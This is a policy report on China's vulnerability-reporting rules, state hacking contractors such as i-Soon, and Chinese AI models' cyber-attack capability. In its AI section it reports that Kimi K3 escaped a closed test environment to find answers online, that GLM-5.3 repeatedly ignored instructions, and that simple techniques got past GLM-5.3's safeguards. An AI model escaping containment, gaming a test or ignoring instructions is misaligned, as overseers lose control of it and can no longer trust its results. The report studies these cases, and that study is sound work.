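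The lists show who can receive the reports, but not which reports the recipients read or how they use them. Outsiders cannot easily check, because MIIT's website is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Cary and Del Rosso also accept that the system could help defenders. If security companies can see the reports, they can watch for attacks on a flaw before a patch exists, which American companies often cannot do.

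Manufacturers seem to get less from the system than the state does. The emergency centre used to publish a few hundred industrial control system flaws a year, but in 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso infer from this drop that MIIT was not passing flaws on to manufacturers, since a patch would have led to a public notice. One foreign company told them that it reported its own flaws to MIIT but received none that others had found.

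That is one anonymous company, and the fall in published flaws has other possible explanations. Researchers may have had less reason to use the centre's voluntary database once MIIT had a compulsory one. Cary told The Record that Chinese agencies often try to outdo each other at the same work, and that the databases reflect this. If so, MIIT may have wanted the reports partly for itself.

### The companies that supply the MSS

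The MSS also collects flaws more directly, outside the RMSV. It runs the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) through one of its offices, as Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* showed in 2017. Security companies that become official supporters of the CNNVD must meet a quota. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 people to look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, including five rated critical.

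Cary and Del Rosso used these quotas to estimate the supply. The CNNVD had 151 supporting companies in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. If every company met the minimum for its tier, together they would employ 1,190 researchers and provide 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical.

Only the number of companies is a count. The true supply of flaws could be much larger, or smaller if the MSS does not enforce its quotas. The minimum averages about 13 flaws per company a year, and such a quota gives companies a reason to submit trivial ones. The 141 critical flaws are probably a better guide to what hackers could use, though some will be in obscure or purely Chinese products.

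Recorded Future found statistical signs that the MSS was using its vulnerability database, the CNNVD, to help hackers. The CNNVD tended to delay publishing serious flaws, apparently while the MSS considered them for its own operations or while hackers were already using them. In 2018 the company reported that the CNNVD had altered its publication dates to hide the delays. These findings are the best evidence that the MSS considers flaws for hacking before making them public, but they predate the RMSV by years.

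The Chinese databases do not hold back every flaw. *Red Vulns Rising*, a study by Edwards for the security company Bitsight, found about 1,400 flaws that they published before anyone else, often by several months, though some may have been of little use to an intruder.

The government also pays people to look for flaws. In 2021, MIIT launched a project on internet-connected vehicles with the stated aim of making them safer. It funded at least 61 research contracts, and researchers at a laboratory it probably supported have posted attacks on foreign cars, including Teslas. The researchers must report what they find to one of MIIT's databases, according to Cary and Del Rosso, but they can choose whether to tell a foreign manufacturer.

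### Log4j and reports to foreign companies

The best-known dispute over the new rules concerned Log4j, a free program that a huge range of other software uses to log its activity. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business, privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. By some estimates the flaw affected a tenth of the world's digital systems. About two weeks later Chen warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw online.

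Alibaba had followed standard practice for security researchers, but in December MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information, apparently because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. The penalty was mild compared with the $2.8 billion antitrust fine Alibaba had paid the same year.

Alibaba probably did not break the RMSV. Article 7 requires a company that finds a flaw in someone else's component to tell the supplier, and Alibaba told Apache, which provided Log4j. If Alibaba's own products contained Log4j, as is likely, it may also have had to report the flaw to MIIT within two days. A source told Scott and colleagues that MIIT had probably relied on the partnership contract instead. Whatever the legal basis, other Chinese companies could see that MIIT expected to hear about serious flaws early, and a cautious company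 would now report more than the RMSV requires.

Western researchers feared that Chinese companies would also report fewer flaws to foreign vendors. Scott and colleagues tested this with public records from Microsoft, Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat, which credit people who report flaws. They looked for a fall in Chinese credits at three dates: the first draft of the reporting rule in July 2020, its publication in July 2021, and the start of enforcement in September 2021.

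Only Microsoft's records showed a fall at one of these dates. Credits to Chinese organisations dropped from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. They averaged 11 a month over the following period, compared with about 27 predicted by a statistical model based on earlier trends.

Qihoo 360 accounted for nearly all of the fall, with 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. The United States had put the company on a trade blacklist on 5 June, so American sanctions explain the fall much better than a Chinese draft law does. Some of the fall may not have been real, because credits to individuals and unidentified sources rose by a similar amount for about five months. Microsoft may have stopped naming Qihoo 360 because it had become awkward to work with.

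The study covered less than a year of the RMSV's operation and could count only flaws that vendors made public. Chinese researchers may therefore have become more reluctant to report flaws abroad since then. But in the best test so far, an American measure reduced Chinese reports more than the RMSV did.

### Contests that produce new flaws

China was keeping software flaws at home before it wrote the RMSV. At hacking contests such as Pwn2Own in Vancouver, teams break into ordinary products using unpublished flaws, and the manufacturers then get the details. Chinese teams dominated these contests until the police ministry barred them from attending. Cary and Del Rosso date the ban to 2017, and Chinese teams were absent from Pwn2Own in March 2018. Qihoo 360's chief executive had called flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Another company, Beijing Chaitin, said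 it would give priority to reporting the flaws it found to the CNNVD.

The most important replacement was the Tianfu Cup, which began in Chengdu in 2018. The following year, Google reported that a flaw from the first contest closely resembled one that hackers had used against Uyghurs (Insurance Journal, 2025). In leaked chats, employees of the hacking contractor i-Soon discussed asking the MPS for zero-days from the contest, meaning flaws not yet known to whoever would have to fix them. These cases are better evidence of a route from Chinese researchers to state hackers than anything public about the RMSV. The first contest took place almost three years before the RMSV came into force, so the state evidently did not need a reporting law to get such flaws.

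Contestants at the 2021 Tianfu Cup won $1.9 million for breaking into products such as Windows, Chrome and the iPhone's operating system. The contest did not take place in 2024 or 2025. The MPS organised its return on 29 and 30 January 2026, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. The ministry had announced it less than two weeks earlier.

VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reports that the targets included the iPhone 17 and AI products, and that one event was for AI agents that look for flaws. The organisers published no results and took the website down afterwards. Prizes came to only 1 million yuan ($140,000), while the privately organised Matrix Cup offered almost twenty times as much in 2024. With smaller prizes, the best teams seem more likely to take a valuable flaw elsewhere,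 although VPN Central suggests that the change means a focus on quality.

Chinese researchers are also increasingly looking for flaws in Chinese products, according to Natto Thoughts, a research group that studies Chinese hacking. Flaws in a Huawei phone are useful for defending Chinese networks and for police surveillance within China, but less useful for hacking a US government agency.

### Counting zero-days

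If state hackers were getting flaw reports through the RMSV, they would probably use more flaws that have no patch. Microsoft reported such an increase among Chinese groups in 2022 and said the RMSV was a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso warn that less than a year of data is too little to show a trend, but in their conclusion they treat the increase as a sign that hackers are using the reports.

The number of zero-days that Google attributed to Chinese espionage groups rose from seven in 2022 to twelve in 2023, then fell to five in 2024. The RMSV was in force in all three years, so it cannot by itself explain these changes. The numbers are also small enough that one busy group could change the total, and they exclude flaws that Google did not notice or could not attribute.

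Strictly defined, a zero-day is a flaw the provider doesn't yet know about, so a provider's report to MIIT cannot contain one in its own product. Google counts any flaw that hackers used before a patch was publicly available, which could include flaws from MIIT's database. But hackers would often find a flaw from a contest or a contractor more useful, since nobody would yet be working on a patch.

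Chinese hackers can also find flaws themselves or buy them, and some may learn of them from Western companies. Microsoft runs a programme that warns security companies about flaws shortly before it releases patches. Natto Thoughts pointed out in July 2025 that the programme's Chinese members had promised Microsoft secrecy, but Chinese policy encouraged or required them to report flaws to the state. Bloomberg reported the next month that Microsoft had restricted what Chinese members receive.

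To prove that state hackers used a report made under the RMSV, investigators would need to know when MIIT received the report and when the hackers first used the flaw. They would also have to rule out other ways the hackers could have learned of the flaw. MIIT does not publish the dates on which it receives reports. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that the practice does not happen, and the MSS's earlier use of the CNNVD makes it more likely that it does.

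### What the United States does with flaws

American intelligence agencies also keep flaws secret so that they can use them. When a US agency finds a serious one, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the vendor or keep it secret. The US government published the charter for this procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in 2017. Britain, Canada and Australia have published parts of their own procedures, but China has published nothing comparable.

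Under the American process, the public does not learn which flaws the agencies keep, and the charter allows exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with partners. The main difference from China is how the government learns of flaws. American agencies have to find them, buy them or wait for someone to volunteer them, because no general American law requires software companies to report every unpatched flaw to the government.

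European rules are closer to China's. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to notify the authorities within 24 hours, according to Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). This duty covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting, so a report reveals much less than one made under China's RMSV, which also covers flaws that no attacker has yet discovered.

### When AI finds flaws in bulk

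AI could greatly increase the number of flaws reported to the Chinese state, because providers that use it to check their own products have to report what they find. Security companies could also use AI to fill their CNNVD quotas. Qihoo 360 says its AI system has found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026), although there are doubts about how the company describes some of them.

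Many of these systems' findings still need sorting. Mandiant's AI system found more than 100 genuine critical flaws in two days during one investigation, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Over ten months, the system generated tens of thousands of findings, but only 12 had received an official identification number by August 2026, and about a dozen more were going through disclosure. Some of the others were presumably false alarms or flaws in customers' private software.

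The RMSV is poorly suited to such volumes. It sets no minimum severity for reportable flaws, and it is unclear whether a provider "discovers" a flaw when an AI system flags it or when an engineer confirms it. A cautious company could therefore send MIIT thousands of unchecked findings. Scott and colleagues already doubted in 2022 that the ministry could handle the reports it was demanding.

The United States has had the same problem with voluntary reports. Submissions to its national flaw database rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). In April 2026 NIST, which runs the database, stopped trying to analyse every flaw and began to prioritise the most dangerous ones. China began preparing for some of this in 2019, when a research institute under MIIT hired a company to build a system that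 checks flaws and scores their severity automatically. An intelligence service would instead need to sort flaws by whether its targets use the affected product, but AI could help with that too.

Beijing appears not to have amended the RMSV since 2021. The closest new rules are the cybersecurity labelling measures, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Even the lowest, one-star label requires a product's maker to have a system for managing flaws and to keep fixing them, according to GMT8 Press. ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Cybersecurity Labeling Rules as Local Hospitals Tighten Network Audits* (2026) reports that the internet regulator is consulting until 20 December on a second list of products for the scheme. These rules should make Chinese products safer, but they do not add a duty to report flaws to the MSS.

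Faster patching would make the reports less useful to Chinese state hackers. If AI helps a provider release a patch within a day, MIIT may receive the report only after the flaw is public. The state's hackers could still attack anyone who had not installed the patch, which can take years in factories and hospitals, but they would no longer have a head start over hackers from other countries.

The state would also need the reports less if its own AI systems could find the same flaws. Finding them is easiest in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. A foreign manufacturer that searches its own unpublished code can find flaws that outsiders would probably miss, so its reports to MIIT would stay valuable for longer.

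## Companies and contractors that hack for the state

The hackers who exploit software flaws for China's intelligence services often work for small private companies. This business became much easier to study in February 2024, when an unknown person posted more than 570 internal files from one such contractor, i-Soon, on the developer site GitHub. American prosecutors added their own account in March 2025, when they published charges against twelve Chinese hackers and police officers.

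### Buyers, sellers and middlemen

Most of the known buyers are local. The police and the MSS do much of their work through provincial and city bureaus, and a bureau that wants a critic's emails can hire a contractor itself, according to China Brief's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*. Because the bureaus sometimes operate independently of one another, a company can sell similar services to many of them.

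The company that wins a contract may not do all the work. The Record reports that public agencies often buy through subcontractors and other go-betweens in the security industry. i-Soon sold to other technology companies. Defense One (2024) reports that one in Shaanxi province paid it $22,800 for a "data acquisition service", and suggests that i-Soon was supplying contractors favoured by their local police.

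Brokers sell data that others have stolen. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, the hacker Yin Kecheng stole data, and his associate Zhou Shuai sold some of it through i-Soon. Only some of the pair's customers had links to the Chinese government or military. Investigators also tie Yin to the breach of the US Treasury in late 2024. The intruders reached at least 400 computers and took more than 3,000 files. *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (Schneier, 2025) reports that Yin had told a colleague he wanted to break into a big target and earn enough to buy a car.

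Prosecutors say that hackers like these often broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards. This arrangement saves the state money, because the hacker bears the cost of a failed or unwanted intrusion. But speculative hacking leaves more networks open to other intruders, and hackers may sell other buyers the data that the government does not want. It is also less suited to long-term spying, because a hacker who needs a quick sale has little reason to spend years hidden in a power company's network.

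Some companies that look private are fronts for provincial state security departments. Hainan's department set up Hainan Xiandun, the company behind the hacking group APT40. American prosecutors say Hubei's department set up Wuhan XRZ around 2010. Such front companies work closely with the departments that created them. i-Soon, by contrast, had to find its own customers, and it ended up in disputes with former employees and a competitor.

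### i-Soon's customers

i-Soon dates from 2010, and its chief executive, Wu Haibo, was an early member of China's first patriotic hacking group, according to the security company HarfangLab. Estimates of its size vary. HarfangLab gives it roughly 70 employees in all, whereas heise online's *I-S00N leak* reports that German intelligence counted 70 people on its attack campaigns alone. American prosecutors say it had more than 100 employees at times.

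The research group Natto Thoughts counted 120 agreements in the files from i-Soon's Chengdu office. Of these, 66 were with police bureaus and departments, 22 with state security bureaus and departments, and 31 with other public bodies, state-owned companies and universities. The remaining agreement, with the PLA, was the only one marked secret. Drew Thompson, a former American defence official, told China Brief that none of the customers was a ministry. However, Defense One found a contract with a research institute of the police ministry, so i-Soon had at least one customer linked to the central government.

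In the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked with at least 43 police and state security bureaus in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. Mainland China has 31 province-level governments, so i-Soon could have worked in all of them, but the prosecutors' count may include ordinary cities.

In a leaked contract, probably from late 2022, i-Soon offered the Bayingolin police in Xinjiang stolen data on Uyghurs who might return from abroad. The data came from airlines, telecoms operators and government bodies in several Asian countries. The company also offered to train officers for proficiency tests, plan courses with local schools and equip the police to run their own hacking operations.

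The American charges describe similar work against Chinese critics abroad. In 2017 i-Soon allegedly sold the police a spreadsheet of IP addresses in China that people had used to visit the website of a New York newspaper opposed to the Party. By 2023 it had access to about 200 email addresses at a large American religious organisation, and it tried to sell that access to both ministries.

i-Soon did worse against better-protected targets. In 2017 its staff tried to get into more than 100 email accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and failed. It had more luck with universities. China Brief reports that it seems to have been inside the systems of Sciences Po, a French university, for almost ten years.

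No court has tested the American charges, and the defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced them. Fortune (2025) reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations a "smear". The leak is stronger evidence than the charges in one respect, because the files were never meant to be public. But many of them are sales material, and a company selling hacking tools has good reason to exaggerate. HarfangLab thought i-Soon's tools for influencing opinion looked overblown.

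### What a provincial bureau could buy

The indictment and the leaked price lists make it possible to estimate what a bureau got for its money.

| What i-Soon sold | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of one hacked email inbox | About $10,000 to $75,000 | Indictment |
| Email collection platform | 900,000 yuan ($125,000) for one year, 2.4 million for three | Leak |
| Platform for monitoring and controlling Twitter accounts | 700,000 yuan ($97,000) for one year, 1.5 million for three | Leak |

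The $125,000 probably bought a year's use of the whole platform, as China Brief interprets it, rather than monitoring of a single email address, as Defense One does. Few customers would pay that much for one address when i-Soon would break into an inbox for $75,000 or less.

Prosecutors say i-Soon took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021. If it took in $30 million, all from the 43 bureaus, each bureau would have spent an average of about $700,000, or 5 million yuan. Both assumptions are rough, but the result is a plausible budget for a keen provincial customer.

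A bureau with 5 million yuan could rent both platforms for a year and spend the remaining 3.4 million on access to 47 inboxes at the lowest price or six at the highest. That is enough to watch a province's best-known critics abroad, but not to cover much of a foreign government. The scale comes from the number of customers. If all 43 bureaus bought the same package, i-Soon would have to break into between 258 and about 2,000 inboxes a year.

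The same 5 million yuan would pay about 32 technicians at i-Soon's wages. A bureau might get more hacking that way, but it would have to find the technicians, manage them and keep paying them when it had no targets.

i-Soon also charged extra to analyse what it stole. This is probably the part of its business that AI threatens most, since a language model can now translate and summarise a stolen inbox for very little. Cheaper analysis would let a bureau get more out of each inbox, or do the analysis itself. But i-Soon's alleged hacking ended in or around 2023, and neither the leaked prices nor the charges show how much today's contractors use AI.

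### Pay, complaints and bid-rigging

Most technical staff in i-Soon's Chengdu office earned 10,000 to 16,000 yuan a month in October 2022. The three best-paid earned between 19,000 and 21,500, and support staff earned as little as 3,500. These are ordinary wages for a Chinese security company. The most expensive inbox cost $75,000, about three and a half years of a technician's pay.

In the leaked chats, employees complained about their pay and threatened to leave. One called the police clients stupid and wanted to stop working for them because the work brought too much heartache and no money.

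To win customers, contractors took officials out for banquets, heavy drinking and late-night karaoke, according to Kang and Soo in *Chinese hacking industry linked to the state through connections, alcohol, and sex*. Mei Danowski of Natto Thoughts told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Independent, that the industry depends on "who you know, who you dine and wine with".

Executives at i-Soon also worked with those at Chengdu 404, a rival whose staff the United States had charged in 2020, to fix bids at the expense of their government customers. Chengdu 404 later sued i-Soon over a contract.

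### Salt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Knownsec

i-Soon is the best-documented contractor, but that doesn't make it typical. In August 2025, 23 agencies from 13 countries linked three other companies to intrusions that partly overlap with Salt Typhoon, the campaign against telephone companies. They are Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, and they sell cyber products and services to the MSS and the PLA, according to the NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency. The activity goes back to at least 2021 and has also hit governments, transport, hotels and military infrastructure.

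The attribution is more credible because so many governments agree on it, although they may have relied on some of the same intelligence. The agencies published technical details of the intrusions but no contracts, so outsiders cannot tell what each company did or who gave the orders.

The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, reports in *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign* that the intruders had considerable success with flaws that were already public and did not need zero-days. One of the most successful known Chinese spying campaigns therefore seems to have relied little on the unpatched flaws that companies must report to MIIT.

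Integrity Tech, a company listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, runs practice ranges for many Chinese hacking contests. In 2024 the FBI, with a court's approval, took over the company's network of hijacked devices, a kind of network that hides where an intrusion comes from. American investigators found a database with more than 1.2 million records of devices that had been part of it. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said at the time that the company's chairman had publicly admitted collecting intelligence for Chinese security agencies. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Integrity Tech over its role in intrusions by the hacking group Flax Typhoon. The company rejected the accusation.

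The Knownsec leak of November 2025 is harder to judge than the i-Soon leak, partly because far fewer people have examined the files. Knownsec is a Beijing security company that runs ZoomEye, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Press reports described more than 12,000 leaked files, including a list of foreign organisations whose data the company held. The data included Indian immigration records and South Korean call records. Holding stolen data does not prove that Knownsec stole it, because security companies collect data that others have leaked, and Chinese brokers sell stolen data.

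| Company | Alleged role | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | Hacking for police and state security bureaus | Leak and indictment |
| Shanghai Heiying | Zhou Shuai's company, used for his hacking | US sanction, and an indictment of Zhou |
| Sichuan Juxinhe | Salt Typhoon | Multinational advisory and US sanction |
| Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong, Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie | Salt Typhoon | Multinational advisory |
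| Integrity Tech | Flax Typhoon's network of hijacked devices | Court-approved FBI seizure and US sanction |
| Knownsec | Collecting data on foreign targets | Leak, as journalists and researchers interpret it |

Some claims about these companies rest only on a security vendor's inference. For example, the American company Palo Alto Networks linked i-Soon to a 2022 attack on Comm100, a Canadian provider of customer chat software, by matching details in the leak to earlier technical findings. The match is good evidence but not proof, because other hackers can share or buy the same tools.

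### Cyber militias

Militia members in China are civilians who train part-time and can be called up by the military. Cyber militias recruit people with technical jobs, and their employers often host the units. In 2011 the Financial Times described units at Nanhao, a technology company in Hebei province.

A 2013 PLA textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, divides China's network forces into the military's own specialists, military-authorised teams in civilian bodies such as the MSS and MPS, and outside groups that the military can mobilise. Militias are the most organised of these outside groups.

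The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission named the Strategic Support Force as the body that could mobilise cyber militias. That force no longer exists, and it is unclear who would command the militias in a war. They would most likely repair and defend Chinese networks, where telecoms engineers already know the equipment. No well-known intrusion into a foreign network has been publicly attributed to a militia unit.

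Militias involve more direct state control than contractors do, because the military can call up members without offering them payment. They are also much less proven. A part-time unit that trains a few days a year would struggle to match a company whose staff break into networks full time.

### What the PLA buys in public

The PLA publishes some of its contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two of these contracts, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. Two-thirds of these vendors were less than 15 years old.

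The newer suppliers won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But where the notices gave a value, the newer suppliers received $100.8 million, about 26 percent of the money that went to the 338 organisations. State-owned companies received $242.9 million, and their average contract was worth more than four times as much.

The label "nontraditional" also doesn't fit some of these companies well. iFlytek Digital, which won the most contracts (20), used to belong to iFlytek, an AI company that helped build China's voice surveillance. iFlytek executives took it over in 2021. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA a combat drone, had a founder from a state aircraft institute and funding from two regional governments. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many vendors almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. They also say it is unclear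 whether military-civil fusion caused the newer companies' success.

iFlytek Digital's contracts with the PLA included speech translation and software to help commanders make decisions. Other companies sold the PLA drones, flight simulators and systems for analysing ocean data. The number of notices rose by about 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. These counts come from the study, although the study's stated increase is 16 percent.

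The study does not report how many of the contracts concerned cyber operations, and its method would have missed many such contracts. The researchers searched for possible AI contracts using a long list of Chinese terms, such as "machine learning", "drone swarm" and "face recognition". None of the terms means hacking, network security or software flaws, so a contract for an intrusion tool would appear only if it also used one of the listed terms.

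In a follow-up study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from the same two years and found a number that concerned cyber operations. They did not count requests by task because some were vague and others covered several tasks. They were also unsure whether every cyber request involved AI.

Most of the cyber examples that Probasco and colleagues describe are defensive. The PLA wanted software to detect intruders, find back doors and trace attacks to their source. It also asked for AI to test encryption methods, including MISTY1, which the Japanese government used until 2013. The researchers suspect that the PLA wants to read old Japanese messages as well as current ones. Many requests gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experimental. The documents do not show whether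 any of the products worked.

Public notices are a poor source of evidence on offensive hacking, because i-Soon's one contract with the PLA was secret and other contracts for breaking into foreign networks probably are too. The two studies show that newer companies sell AI to the Chinese military and that the military wants AI for cyber operations, but not that those companies have improved the military's hacking.

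### What the state gains and loses

Contractors give the state more hackers than its own services employ. China Brief sees the heavy use of contractors as a sign that the services do not have enough people of their own. Kang and Soo report in *Behind the doors of a Chinese hacking company* that the agencies hired contractors to cut costs and extend their reach. i-Soon's people could work on only so many targets at once, so Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, overstates the supply of hacking when it calls it "limitless" in *The i-Soon-Leaks, part 2*. Still, a bureau can drop a contractor when it has no work for it, and another bureau can hire the same people the next month.

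Using contractors also gives Beijing some deniability, though probably less than people assume. American prosecutors named two police officers who allegedly gave i-Soon its targets, and Beijing denies hacking whether contractors or its own officers are responsible. Lin argues that China accepts being identified in some campaigns because the information is worth more than the embarrassment. But contractors make it harder to establish who ordered a particular intrusion, which may matter in a crisis when another government is deciding how to respond.

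Hiring contractors has drawbacks for the state. Rival contractors rigged bids, and different bureaus could pay for the same stolen data. *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (Krebs, 2024) reports that i-Soon's staff confused their target lists and hacked the wrong university. *Same Same, but Different* (Margin Research, 2024) also found that Qihoo 360, whose antivirus software is installed on many Chinese computers, had invested in i-Soon and may have sold it customers' personal data. If so, the contractor market put Chinese citizens' own information at risk.

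Leaks are the most serious drawback of using contractors. One set of leaked files exposed i-Soon's customers, prices, tools and staff, and researchers used the files to reinterpret years of earlier intrusions. A ministry can lose its secrets too, but contracting creates more places to guard, because dozens of small companies hold copies of stolen data and employ people who feel underpaid.

Some of the waste may be deliberate. China Brief suggests that Beijing could be letting agencies duplicate one another's work so that they compete rather than conspire against the leadership. Its other, simpler explanation is that the system is disorganised, which better fits the banquets and bid-rigging.

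The market probably helps the state more than it hurts it, at least for collecting large amounts of ordinary information. A bureau that wants a dissident's emails can tolerate corruption as long as it gets them. For the most sensitive work, the risk of a leak matters more, so the services have reason to use their own officers or front companies. Salt Typhoon may be an exception, but it is not known how independent the three companies are. The hacking group QTFY was still offering its services to state customers more than two years after the i-Soon leak, which suggests that those customers have not lost interest.

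### Other countries' contractors

Many governments buy hacking tools or services from private companies. Israel's NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to dozens of state customers, and leaked files from the Russian company NTC Vulkan, published in 2023, described cyber tools for Russia's military and security services. Forbes reported in November 2025 that US Cyber Command had given Twenty Technologies, which Lin runs, a contract worth up to $12.6 million for offensive cyber work.

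Leaks also happen in other countries. Edward Snowden was working for a private contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, when he took files from the NSA in 2013.

Chinese contractors often do more of the hacking themselves than foreign spyware vendors do. NSO says it sells spyware to governments, which choose the targets and run the operations. i-Soon also sold tools, but it broke into networks itself too, sometimes without an order, and offered the results to several bureaus. Its customers included city police forces, whereas local police in the United States do not normally commission intrusions into foreign ministries.

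The legal risk also differs between the United States and China. An American company that broke into a foreign government's email without official authority and then offered the contents to several agencies would risk prosecution. Hacking is also a crime in China, but i-Soon's largest group of customers was the police, who would have been responsible for investigating it.

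## Chinese AI models and flaw-finding tools

A ministry or contractor that wants to hack with AI needs a capable model, computers to run it on, software that turns the model into an AI agent, and specialists who can tell real results from false ones. An AI agent can carry out a long task using tools and little human input. China is no longer short of models, because its companies publish some of the world's best models for hacking. Anyone can download them, including China's security services and the people they spy on.

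Public tests focus on the model because it is the easiest part of an AI system to compare. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing the model alone understates the risk, which depends on the whole system of model, software, tools and freedom to act. Booz Allen, a consultancy, sells cyber services to the US government, so it has a commercial interest in alarming conclusions. But it is probably right that well-designed software can get much better results from an ordinary model.

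Specialists are still necessary because the models are unreliable. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, escaped a closed test environment to look for the answers online. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security research firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). An intelligence service that hopes to stay hidden in a foreign network for years would be unwise to leave such an agent unsupervised.

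### How good the models are

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published the newest evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on 8 December. It compares Moonshot's Kimi, released in October, with Mythos, which the American company Anthropic released in June. Each model had to break into simulated company networks on its own. On a small network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos came close. Differences this small could easily be luck, so the models are best regarded as equals.

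Neither model got through the institute's hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models did. Kimi K3.1 Pro has therefore caught up with the best American models from June, but American companies have since released more capable ones. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to remove the intruder, and AISI warns that success on them does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

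Chinese models were much weaker only a few months ago. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks, called exploits, from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It earns points for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

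K3 did worst at the most dangerous stage, where an exploit lets the attacker run any program on the target. It reached that stage with none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it with 20 on average. K3 did better on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in this attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

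Three months later, K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3 percent for K3. AISI's December results also suggest a large improvement.

The other leading Chinese model for hacking is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, announced in August 2026. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about flaws in real software, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8 percent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, well below the average of the best American models in July. The research group Epoch AI points out that finding a flaw and building an exploit are different abilities. Chinese models seem to have caught up sooner at finding flaws than at building exploits. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage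 attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they found that it could build complete exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has a commercial interest in its finding that the same techniques failed against its own models. However, CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

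### The lag behind American models

Testers often express the gap as a lag, the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that performs equally well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry makes a similar estimate for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of cyber tests.

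| Chinese model | Comparable American model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, on short tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on a simulated network | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months | AISI |

The testers used different tasks, so the table does not show a steady trend. Even for a single model, the lag varies by test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks but did worse on the simulated network than a model released seven months earlier. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind on a measure of overall ability, not just hacking, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

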